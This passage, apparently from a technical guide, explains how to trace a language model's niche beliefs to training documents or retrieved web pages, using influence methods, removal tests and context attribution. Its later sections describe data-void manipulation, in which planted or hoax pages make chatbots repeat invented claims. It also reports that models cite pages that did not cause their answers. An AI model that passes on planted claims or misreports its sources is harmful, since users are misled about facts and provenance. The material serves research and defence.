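The obvious remedy is to add up the scores of all the documents from one source. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared such sums with the measured effects of retraining simple classifiers. For each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups of related examples, one group at a time, with each group making up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The sums ranked the groups in nearly the right order but usually underestimated the effect of removing a group.

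For identical copies and a simple classifier, they derived a correction:

effect of removing *k* copies ≈ summed score/(1 − *kc*)

Here *c* is roughly the share of the Hessian's curvature in the relevant direction that each copy supplies. If *c* is 0.09, the correction factor is 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.1, for one copy and 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, for ten copies. The correction is largest when few other documents supply curvature in that direction, as is the case on a niche subject. A sum of scores may therefore badly understate how much a model depends on the only source for an obscure claim.

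*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun et al., 2026) adds a term to the estimate for every pair of documents in the group. When removing either document would move the model in a similar direction, as with two copies, the term is positive and increases the estimated effect of removing both. The added terms brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining for six combinations of small models and datasets, but none of the models was a language model.

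Averaging the scores of a source's documents is riskier than summing them, because an average gives a site with three hundred pages the same score as a site with three similar ones. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which estimates what different data sources are worth to a developer, averages the scores of up to five documents from each source. That might be suitable for judging a source's quality. Counting pages doesn't work either. In one of the datasets Koh and colleagues studied, the number of examples a contributor had written did not predict how much those examples influenced the model's test performance.

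The Penmoor search found 24 different texts that give 1911 as the closing year. All but one probably go back to the county record society. Suppose the exception has an influence score of 0.9, and the other 23 have scores between 0.1 and 0.2 that total 3.3. The exception would then rank first among single documents, perhaps only because nobody copied it. Grouping the texts by origin would put the society well ahead, and the true gap may be wider because sums tend to underestimate the effect of copies.

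The society is then most likely to be the dominant source, but only removing all of its texts together can show whether it is. The test must also remove the newspaper articles, the tourist guides and the mirror of the society's site, or the model could still learn the date from them.

### Access and computing power

Every method needs the model's parameters and the training text, so only the developer could use them on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must have saved and how much work each new question takes.

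| Method | Needed besides parameters and training text | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The original training program | At least one full training run for each document or source |
| TracIn | Checkpoints from different stages of training | A gradient for every document at every checkpoint |
| EK-FAC | Nothing | New gradients for the candidate documents with each batch of questions |
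| TRAK | Nothing | One gradient per document, which can be stored |
| TrackStar | The optimiser's figures for *V* | One gradient per document, which can be stored |
| Bidirectional nudging | Nothing | Two passes through the training text for each question |

Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much computation as training on the whole text once. TRAK and TrackStar require this step only once, so they suit a developer who expects many questions. Bidirectional nudging needs no stored gradients, but its computation must be repeated for each question.

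An investigator with an open model and a modest budget can score only the pages found by a search. For the Penmoor Tramway, that means 83 pages instead of several billion. The investigator should add a few thousand random pages to estimate the Hessian and to learn what score an irrelevant page typically gets. This shortcut will miss any influential page that never names the tramway.

Grosse and colleagues worked only with models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. To trace an assistant's belief, the investigator should check whether the earlier version of the model holds it too, if the developer has published that version. If it does, the investigator should compute the scores on that version. If it doesn't, the source may be in the later training text.

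## Check whether the attribution can be trusted

A page can have the highest influence score even if the model learned the claim somewhere else. Researchers use three tests to check an attribution. In a *statement test*, they check whether the document states the claim. In an *extra-step test*, they train the finished model for one more step on the document and measure how much more probable the answer becomes. In a *removal test*, they retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changes. Only a removal test can show that a source is dominant, but retraining takes so much compute that most published results come from the other two tests.

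### The first fact-tracing benchmark

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for this problem. To know which documents had taught a model a fact, the researchers chose facts the model did not know and trained it further on sentences that stated them. These sentences came from Wikipedia summaries and were labeled with the facts they expressed. For each question, a tracing method had to rank a small set of sentences, only some of which stated the fact.

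The researchers scored the rankings by *mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR:

MRR = (1/*n*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of questions, and each *r* is the rank of the first document that states the fact. If the ranks for three questions are 1, 4 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3, or 0.45. A method that ranks such a document first for every question scores 1.

BM25, a keyword-search formula, beat methods based on gradients or on the model's internal representations, although it doesn't use the model at all. One likely reason is that the questions shared many words with the sentences stating the facts. Another is what the researchers call saturation. If the model almost knew a fact already, training on sentences that state it barely changes the parameters, so influence methods have little to detect. To avoid both problems, the researchers built a second dataset about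 5,000 made-up entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". Influence methods were much more competitive on this dataset, especially when the wording of the facts varied.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

On the C4 collection, keyword search had been better at finding text that states a fact, and TrackStar at finding text that influences the answer. Chang and colleagues found the same split when they ranked 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia summaries:

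| Sentences chosen by | MRR | Facts with a stating sentence in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Labels (sentences known to state the fact) | – | – | 0.52% |

Results on small benchmarks can be misleading, as TRAK's were. When Chang and colleagues tested it with only about 300 distractors per question, as in earlier research, its MRR was 0.401, equivalent to always ranking the first correct sentence second or third. Among 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001, equivalent to always ranking that sentence thousandth. They attributed the poor result to TRAK applying its log-odds formula to a whole passage instead of to each token, and to it not scaling gradients to the same length.

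The extra-step test favours influence methods because the effect of one training step depends on the same dot product of gradients that influence scores start from. The test also measures what a document would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during training. In the Wikipedia test, the model had trained on C4, so the candidates weren't its training text.

The statement test also has errors. C4 has no labels, so Chang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a passage stated a fact. When they checked 200 of its judgements by hand, 13% of the passages it had accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did state it.

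Many of TrackStar's top passages on C4 were recognisably connected to the answer but didn't state the fact. For moderately common facts, with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names in the fact. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer, which might make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. Some passages supported the answer indirectly. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a model could guess Dutch. Others were noise, such as the podcast advertisement that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed.

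For a stricter comparison, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that expressed a given fact, to confirm that the model had learned the fact from those sentences. They then tested whether influence methods, including TrackStar, could find those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often did not contain the fact. The paper also cites work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

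One of their techniques is useful for tracing a niche belief. They subtract a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one:

contrast = *I*(document, correct answer) − *I*(document, wrong answer)

For the Penmoor Tramway, an investigator could subtract a page's attribution score for "closed in 1913" from its score for "closed in 1911". If the page only helped the model learn how tramway histories are written, the two scores should be about equal and the difference near zero. A history of another tramway that closed in 1911 could still produce a large difference, so someone has to read the top pages to check which tramway they describe.

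### Why benchmarks disagree about keyword search

In a test from *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), influence methods mostly beat BM25 at finding the altered statements, among 5,473 training examples, that were responsible for a model's false answers. The test consistently replaced some of the answers in simple factual statements with wrong ones, for example changing Microsoft to Google and Italy to Canada. A model trained on these statements, such as that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada, would also say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada.

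The researchers also ran the methods on data from the 2022 benchmark, and the order reversed. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where gradient similarity is a simple influence method that compares the directions of two gradients:

| Test | BM25 | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Altered answers, recall in the top 50 | 0.313 | 0.626 |
| Altered answers, MRR | 0.826 | 0.970 |
| 2022 benchmark, recall in the top 50 | 0.866 | 0.257 |
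| 2022 benchmark, MRR | 0.850 | 0.465 |

The difference comes largely from what counts as a supporting document. In the 2022 benchmark, a supporting document states the fact the question asks about and usually names the same person or place, so keyword search finds it easily. In DATE-LM, the statement about cheese shares almost no words with the question about Ferrero. They are connected because the model has learned to output "Canada" where "Italy" would be right.

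The 2022 benchmark is usually the better guide to beliefs about a niche subject, because the page the model learned from normally names the subject. DATE-LM is a better guide when the page uses another name, such as "the old quarry line", or when the model has generalised from pages about something else. DATE-LM's results also don't favour every influence method. A plain gradient dot product did worse than BM25 on Llama 3.1 8B, while comparing the model's internal representations did almost as well as gradient similarity.

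The removal tests were more consistent. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The model still gave the altered answer 27.3% of the time when BM25 had chosen the examples, but only 1.0% of the time when gradient similarity had. On the 2022 data, the model got 29.3% of answers correct after they removed the examples chosen by LESS, another gradient method, compared with 39.3% after they removed BM25's. Removing BM25's choices did less damage even though BM25 had found far more of the sentences that stated the facts.

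### How repetition and look-alikes hide the source

The existing benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one feature of the training text at a time. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so the benchmark's own documents were the only possible source. In one task, each fact was about a made-up function that always returns the same value. A language model wrote documents about each fact in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The questions took the form "The output of f2(67) is", which none of these documents used.

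If *N* documents state a fact, *Recall@N* is the share of them that a method ranks in its top *N*. With 50 facts, a random ranking scores 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

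TRAK and EK-FAC did worse as the number of documents rose, perhaps partly because the models trained on each document fewer times. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it went through a single document 200 times but each of 50 documents only four times.

Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document, a single line that copied the question's wording and gave the same answer, but about a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 0.06, while BM25 still averaged 0.96 because each function had a unique name.

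In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects, for example that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and any other suitcase to the Cedar queue. The questions used new nouns and new combinations of properties. No influence method scored above 0.32. BM25 again scored 1.00 because the rules and the questions used the same words for the properties.

The researchers traced much of the trouble to dilution. The usual score is an average over all the tokens in a text, and only a few of them state the fact. The documents were about 250 tokens long and the distractors about 12, so the answer counted for far more in a distractor's average. On the web, a distractor might be a one-line directory entry for a different tramway that also closed in 1911.

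### Two corrections to the scores

The first correction replaces the usual loss with the log-odds for every token of the training document. The usual loss shrinks the gradient a hundredfold for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, so tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The other correction is to average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, typically ten. This keeps a long page from ranking below a short one just because it has more irrelevant words.

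With distractors and 50 documents per fact, a plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using only the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. Average gains across all tasks ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

Even with the corrections, TrackStar reached only 0.13 with distractors, perhaps because it scales every gradient to the same length, which may favour short documents. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC did best with both corrections, but its score of 0.55 was well below BM25's. An investigator also has no known correct answers to use when deciding how many tokens to keep.

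### When only one document states the fact

A lone document is not especially hard to trace, because the credit isn't split among copies. On the function task, TRAK and EK-FAC did well with one document even without the corrections. With the corrections, EK-FAC and the plain dot product both reached 1.00.

But the conditions were favorable, because the model had gone through the document 200 times and the methods had only 50 candidates to choose from. Adding one distractor per document cut TRAK's recall to 0.01 and EK-FAC's to 0.07, although the corrections brought EK-FAC back to 0.98. In practice, the methods must distinguish a page about a niche subject from many pages about similar subjects, so the corrections are probably worth using even when there are no copies.

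On the sorting task, models learned almost nothing from one document. They answered 55% of questions correctly when guessing would have given 50%, and Yu and colleagues left them out of the comparison because their scores would have measured noise. If a claim appears on only one web page, the investigator should check that the model holds the belief before scoring anything. A keyword search for the subject's name will probably find the page. Influence scores are more useful for judging whether the model learned the claim from that page or inferred it from pages about similar things.

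### What retraining revealed

Yu and colleagues also ran a removal test on the 2022 benchmark, using a model with 300 million parameters. They picked 50 facts that the model had learned from the benchmark's 1.56 million training examples. Of those examples, 11,522 stated one of the facts. They removed 11,522 examples chosen in various ways, retrained the model, and compared its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on all the examples.

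| Examples removed | Average share of each fact's stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK's choices, original version | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK's choices, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choices, original version | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC's choices, both corrections | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example that stated the facts had little effect. The model could probably infer many of the facts from related examples, or had already learned them in its original training even though it could not yet answer the questions. *TRAK* (2023) had already reported a similar mismatch on this benchmark. BM25 was much better at finding the sentences that state a fact, but removing the examples TRAK chose did more damage. An investigator who relied on the statement test alone would have named thousands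 of examples as sources, although the model could answer most of the questions without them.

Even a large fall in accuracy may not be entirely specific to the chosen facts. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with both corrections also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. Some of those examples had evidently taught the model how to answer that kind of question. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so much of the effect was specific to them.

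A belief can also disappear from a retrained model by chance. Models retrained on all the examples in a different random order got only 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

### FakeWiki and its two ranking methods

The hardest page to rule out is one that covers the right subject but lacks the claim. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests this case with FakeWiki, a benchmark that contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, along with rewordings and look-alikes of them. The look-alikes keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer questions about it. Li and colleagues trained nine open models further on this text and asked them five questions per article. They also disguised the questions in four ways, such as by adding irrelevant text or asking indirectly.

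SteerFuse, one of two proposed methods for ranking the articles, needs no training. The program runs each article through the model and averages the model's internal states into one list of numbers. It makes a similar list from the words of the answer, measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and combines the result with an ordinary text-similarity score.

ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns from answers whose sources are known. It gives each pair of an answer and an article a similarity *s*, and training minimises

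−ln[e^*s*(true source) / (e^*s*(true source) + Σ e^*s*(other article))]

The sum runs over unrelated articles, similar articles and the look-alikes. The loss is low only if the true source scores well above all of them. Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. Recall@10 here is the percentage of questions for which the top ten included the right article or a faithful rewording of it:

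| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Even the better method missed the source for nearly half of the questions, and for more than four-fifths of the indirect ones. The researchers compared eleven text-search methods but did not test BM25 or influence functions, so it is unclear how either would have done. ScoringModel also needs many examples of answers with known sources. An investigator could create them by training an open model on invented articles, but a ranker that works for those articles may not work for pages from the model's original training. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document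 supports an answer but does not prove that the document caused it.

### Checks before naming a dominant source

An investigator should be able to answer yes to the following questions before calling a source dominant:

1. Does the model state the claim consistently with search off, and much more often than it does about invented entities of the same kind?
2. Has someone read the source's pages and confirmed that they state the claim, and that they existed before the model's training text ends?
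3. Did the candidates include look-alikes, such as pages that name the subject without the claim and pages that make the same claim about something else?
4. Do the source's pages still rank near the top with the log-odds and top-token corrections, and after subtracting their scores for a rival answer?
5. Did the investigator group copies, paraphrases and translations with the original before comparing sources?
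6. Does an extra training step on the source's pages raise the probability of the claim more than a step on look-alikes of similar length?
7. Does the belief change or disappear in several models retrained without the whole group, and survive when the investigator removes the other sources instead?

The removal test also needs controls. Here are some invented results for the Penmoor Tramway, each averaged over five retrained models:

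| Pages left out of training | Answers giving 1911 |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| The record society's own 9 pages | 84% |
| All 44 pages from the society, its mirror, the newspaper and the tourist guides | 4% |
| 44 pages about other tramways | 86% |
| The enthusiast's 31 pages | 87% |
| The one page with a possibly separate account | 85% |

Removing only the society's own pages would have made the society look unimportant. Removing all 44 pages nearly eliminates the belief, while removing 44 pages about other tramways does not. The investigator should also ask the retrained models when other tramways closed. If they still answer correctly, they have lost this date rather than the ability to answer such questions. The society is then the dominant source, provided that the newspaper and the guides took the date from it.

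Instead of retraining a large model, the investigator can train a small open model further on ordinary text, with and without the society's pages, which takes less compute. This can show that a model can learn the claim from the pages, but not that the larger model did. Without a removal test on the larger model itself, the investigator should call the society the most likely source rather than the dominant one.

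## Trace the pages behind an answer that used web search

If a model makes a claim only when web search is on, that claim is much easier to trace than a belief in the model's weights. The possible sources are a handful of pages instead of billions of training documents, and the investigator can withhold a page and ask the question again in seconds. The answer's citations are the natural place to start, but a model can cite a page that had no effect on what it wrote.

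### From question to citation

A web-searching model first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns matching pages, and a ranking program picks the most promising ones. The model then writes its answer with the selected text in its context and adds citations. It may search several times before it answers, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

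On a niche subject, the wording of the query can determine which pages the model finds. Suppose a user asks why the Penmoor Tramway closed, and the model searches for "Penmoor Tramway closure". Pages that contain those words will rank higher, so the model may never see a well-researched page that uses the name "the old quarry line" instead.

Commercial services reveal little about the later steps, but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system. It used Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. For each question, a BM25 keyword search returned 30 short passages from Wikipedia. A second program reranked them and passed the top five to the model. The model predicted which were relevant and then which to cite, wrote an answer without citations, and finally wrote one with them.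 A passage could drop out at any of these steps.

Guerra and colleagues sort pages by what becomes of them in the answer:

| Outcome | Content in the answer | Link to the page | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Yes | Yes | The answer links the claim to the page |
| Used without citation | Yes | No | The answer contains the page's trace markers |
| Listed only | No | Yes | The page is in the source list, but nothing in the answer comes from it |
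| Retrieved and ignored | No | No | Only a log of retrieved pages shows it |

Most retrieved pages go uncited. Guerra and colleagues gave ChatGPT hard research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. They analysed 229 pages that ChatGPT had cited and 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited, a ratio of about 1 to 41. Ordinary questions probably need far fewer pages. The researchers could count uncited pages only because ChatGPT exposed its search logs, which the other two services they tested did not. They reported to OpenAI, as a vulnerability, that ChatGPT's interface revealed its internal search queries, so later investigators may see less.

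Without a log, an investigator cannot tell whether the model ignored a page or never retrieved it. Saving every cited and listed page immediately is still worthwhile, because the same question may bring up different pages a week later.

### Citations that fit an answer they did not cause

A citation is correct if the cited page supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call it *faithful* only if the page also helped cause the claim. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its weights, then find a retrieved page that supports the answer and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*, and the result looks exactly like an answer the model took from the page.

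Researchers tested how carefully Command R+ chose its citations by adding short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents and asking the questions again. The added phrases had no context, so they didn't support the claims. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

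These figures show that the model often chose citations by matching words, but not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers had planted the phrases to attract citations. The claims may also have come from other retrieved pages rather than the model's weights. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

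Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a claim in a model's answer came from its weights even though the model had retrieved pages containing the claim. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model then gave the false number, it had relied on the passages; if it repeated the original, it had relied on its weights.

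Six open models were tested on 800 questions each. The share of claims that came from the models' weights ranged from 1.2% for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and was 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the passages.

The result depends on how far off the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The model probably answers from its weights when a page gives an absurd date, so the smallest change is likely the best guide to normal behaviour. An earlier version of the test gave rates roughly twice as high because the passages' titles still contained the original dates.

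Checking whether a cited page supports a claim doesn't reliably show whether the model took the claim from that page. Abbas and colleagues ran a standard program for checking support on all six models' answers, and it did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's weights or from the passages. It failed even though the edited passages no longer contained the dates that the model had recalled from its weights.

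Claims from the model's weights should be less common on niche subjects, because the model has less to recall. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the dates and numbers without any passages, and 13.2% of these came from its weights in the main test. The share was 2.9% for the 205 that it could not produce without passages. On a niche subject, the greater danger may be that the model takes a claim from one page and cites another.

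### Withhold pages and ask again

To run a removal test on retrieved pages, the investigator saves them, gives them to the same model with search off, and checks that the model still makes the claim. The next step is to leave out each page in turn and measure

effect of page *i* = *P*(claim | all pages) − *P*(claim | all pages except *i*)

In the Penmoor example, the model said that a landslip closed the tramway, but only with search on. Suppose the answer cites page A, a tourist guide that mentions a wet winter before the closure. The search also returned page B, a walker's blog that blames a landslip. These are the results:

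| Page withheld | Probability that the answer gives a landslip as the cause |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| A, the tourist guide | 0.90 |
| B, the walker's blog | 0.08 |

The guide has an effect of 0.02 and the blog an effect of 0.84, so the claim depends on the blog, although the answer cites the guide. The remaining 0.08 may come from the guide's mention of a wet winter, because the model never mentioned a landslip with search off.

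Copies can hide this dependence. If the search also returns a news site that copied the blog, the probability might be 0.91 without the blog, 0.91 without the news site, and 0.08 without either. An investigator who tested one page at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The investigator should first group copies and rewordings, as in a search of the training text, and then withhold each group as a whole.

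ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes random combinations of sources instead of one source at a time. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses a version that runs the model 64 times, with each source having a 50% chance of being left out of each run. The program then fits the formula

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, *b* is a constant, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score for source *i*. The fitting uses a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter.

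Random removal works fairly well with two copies, because both are missing in about a quarter of the runs. In the landslip example, the left side of the formula is about 2.4 when at least one copy is present and −2.4 when neither is, so before the penalty each copy would get a weight of about 2.4, half of their joint effect. With five copies, all would be missing in only one run in 32, and each would get a weight of about 0.3, so grouping the copies first is still safer.

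Newer methods are designed to reduce the number of runs or apply the scores to more complicated searches. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of removing each source. It also describes earlier shortcuts, such as reusing computations between runs and replacing the original model with one that takes less compute. *Tokengeist* works backwards through a conversation with several turns. This is useful when an agent takes notes on a page and later writes its answer from the notes, since a single removal test might trace the answer to the notes but not to the page. Working backwards improved ContextCite's results for every model tested.

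*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two ways to check such a ranking. An investigator can remove the top-ranked sources and see how far the probability of the answer falls, or check whether the scores predict what happens when other combinations of sources are removed. For an answer that rests on five or ten pages, the investigator can often skip the scores and withhold the pages directly.

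### When the model already knows the claim

Removing pages works well for the landslip because the model cannot produce that claim without search. The closing year is harder to trace this way, because the model gave 1911 in 88% of its answers with search off and would usually still give it if the investigator withheld every page. That shows that the model doesn't need the pages, but not whether it used them when it had them.

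Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could distinguish claims that came from the model's weights from claims that came from the passages, and it did no better than guessing (AUC 0.507). They suggest that removing a passage takes away some support for a claim without creating a conflict between the passage and the weights, which replacing the number does create.

For the tramway, the investigator could change 1911 to 1908 in the text and titles of all the saved pages. The model is following the pages if it then answers "1908" and relying on its weights if it still answers "1911". Some models detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false number but also gave the original and stated that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer shows that the model has the claim from both the pages and its weights.

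Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods. The best one measured how much the passages changed the model's prediction at the disputed number. Its average AUC was 0.79, which they consider too low for practical use. It mostly detected whether the model knew the number, not whether the model had relied on that knowledge. They did not test methods that read a model's hidden states, such as the probe that Brink and colleagues trained to tell whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's own knowledge.

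With a closed model, the investigator usually can't see the probabilities and has to count how many answers make the claim. Thirty answers per setting are too few to distinguish 92% from 90%, but enough to show a fall from 92% to 8%. Giving a model saved pages also differs slightly from letting it search, since the search service may have selected different passages or added instructions. If the model doesn't repeat the original claim when given all the saved pages, the investigator can't learn anything about the original answer from the removal test.

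A source can cause one answer without being dominant. To test for dominance, the investigator should also run a live search that excludes the blog and its copies. If the search finds an independent page that gives a landslip as the cause, the model will probably make the same claim without the blog or its copies.

### A test with 56 invented claims

A *data void* is a search query for which little or no reliable material exists. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for search engines. A search engine's user can at least see that the results are an odd mixture of blogs and forums, while a chatbot turns the same results into a fluent answer.

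Guerra and colleagues built 56 data voids around invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. They chose harmless claims and used ChatGPT to check that there was little or nothing about them online. They then published one web page for each claim, with trace markers such as the name of a non-existent "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". After the experiment they took all the pages down.

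Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a sceptical question about each claim, which gave 504 responses. The invented page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. The models cited it in 144 responses, used it without citation in 5, and only listed it in 7. The 15 pages on sites with low visibility to search engines never appeared, while the 41 with medium or high visibility appeared in 42.3% of the responses about their claims.

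Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page's content, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. So 109 of the 504 responses, or about 22%, passed on invented material without any warning. Pooling the researchers' counts by tone and by model gives these rates:

| | Invented page appeared | Warning, if the answer cited or used the page |
|---|---|---|
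| Neutral question | 31.0% | 16.0% |
| Excited question | 33.9% | 25.5% |
| Sceptical question | 28.0% | 40.9% |
| ChatGPT | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini | 33.3% | 17.9% |
| Sonar Pro | 29.8% | 31.3% |

Neither tone nor model had a statistically significant effect on whether the page appeared. The data rule out effects large enough to double or halve the odds relative to the average, but smaller ones are possible. Sceptical questions made warnings significantly more likely, but more than half of the answers to sceptical questions that cited or used a page gave no warning.

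The vocabulary of the question may matter more than its tone. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to the neutral question, the page appeared in 39.3% of ChatGPT's responses instead of 28.6%. An investigator who borrows words from a suspected page may therefore cause the model to retrieve it, and then overestimate how often ordinary users see its claims.

The 31% is an average over artificial cases, and another mix of sites would have given a different figure. Some pages appeared in all nine responses about their claim and others in none, and the factors the researchers varied explained only part of the difference. Every question also mentioned the invented term or claim. The figure therefore shows that a chatbot can rely on a single page, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens when someone asks about a real niche subject.

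### Two champions and a disease

Three well-known hoaxes worked in the same way, though less systematically. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Germain, whom Schneier (2026) quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, the systems almost certainly got the claim through search, since a day is too short to collect the page and train new models on it.

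Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have resisted the hoax because it was more discerning or just because it was slower to pick up the page. Gizmodo also found that the other answers soon changed. Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, mentioned Germain's claim but labeled it fake, and it linked to both his page and the coverage of the hoax. Reporting on the experiment had added pages on a subject that previously had few, so anyone tracing the original answer later would have retrieved different pages.

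In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, the security researcher Ron Stoner describes inventing a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt! and awarding himself the title. He made the claim in a press release on his own website and in a paragraph he added to Wikipedia that cited the press release. Several leading models then named him as champion. Stoner wrote both pages, so they count as one source, even though they seemed to confirm each other. The Wikipedia paragraph had been up since early 2025, and someone removed it within minutes of his publishing the story.

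Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT also told users whether their symptoms might mean they had bixonimania, the invented eye condition. The fake papers included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and listed the Galactic Triad as a funder. The preprint server has since taken them down. Bixonimania also came up in answers to questions that didn't name it, so a page that describes ordinary symptoms in enough detail can evidently affect answers about them.

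Only the hot-dog reports name a model that was not fooled. These cases don't show how often hoaxes succeed, because people rarely write about the ones that chatbots ignore.

### Russian propaganda and the gaps it fills

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes cite Russian propaganda sites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), this collection of Kremlin-linked websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard believes it aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. On this account, the network publishes so many articles that its false claims flood search results and training text.

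In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue instead that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little or nothing about a claim. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses.

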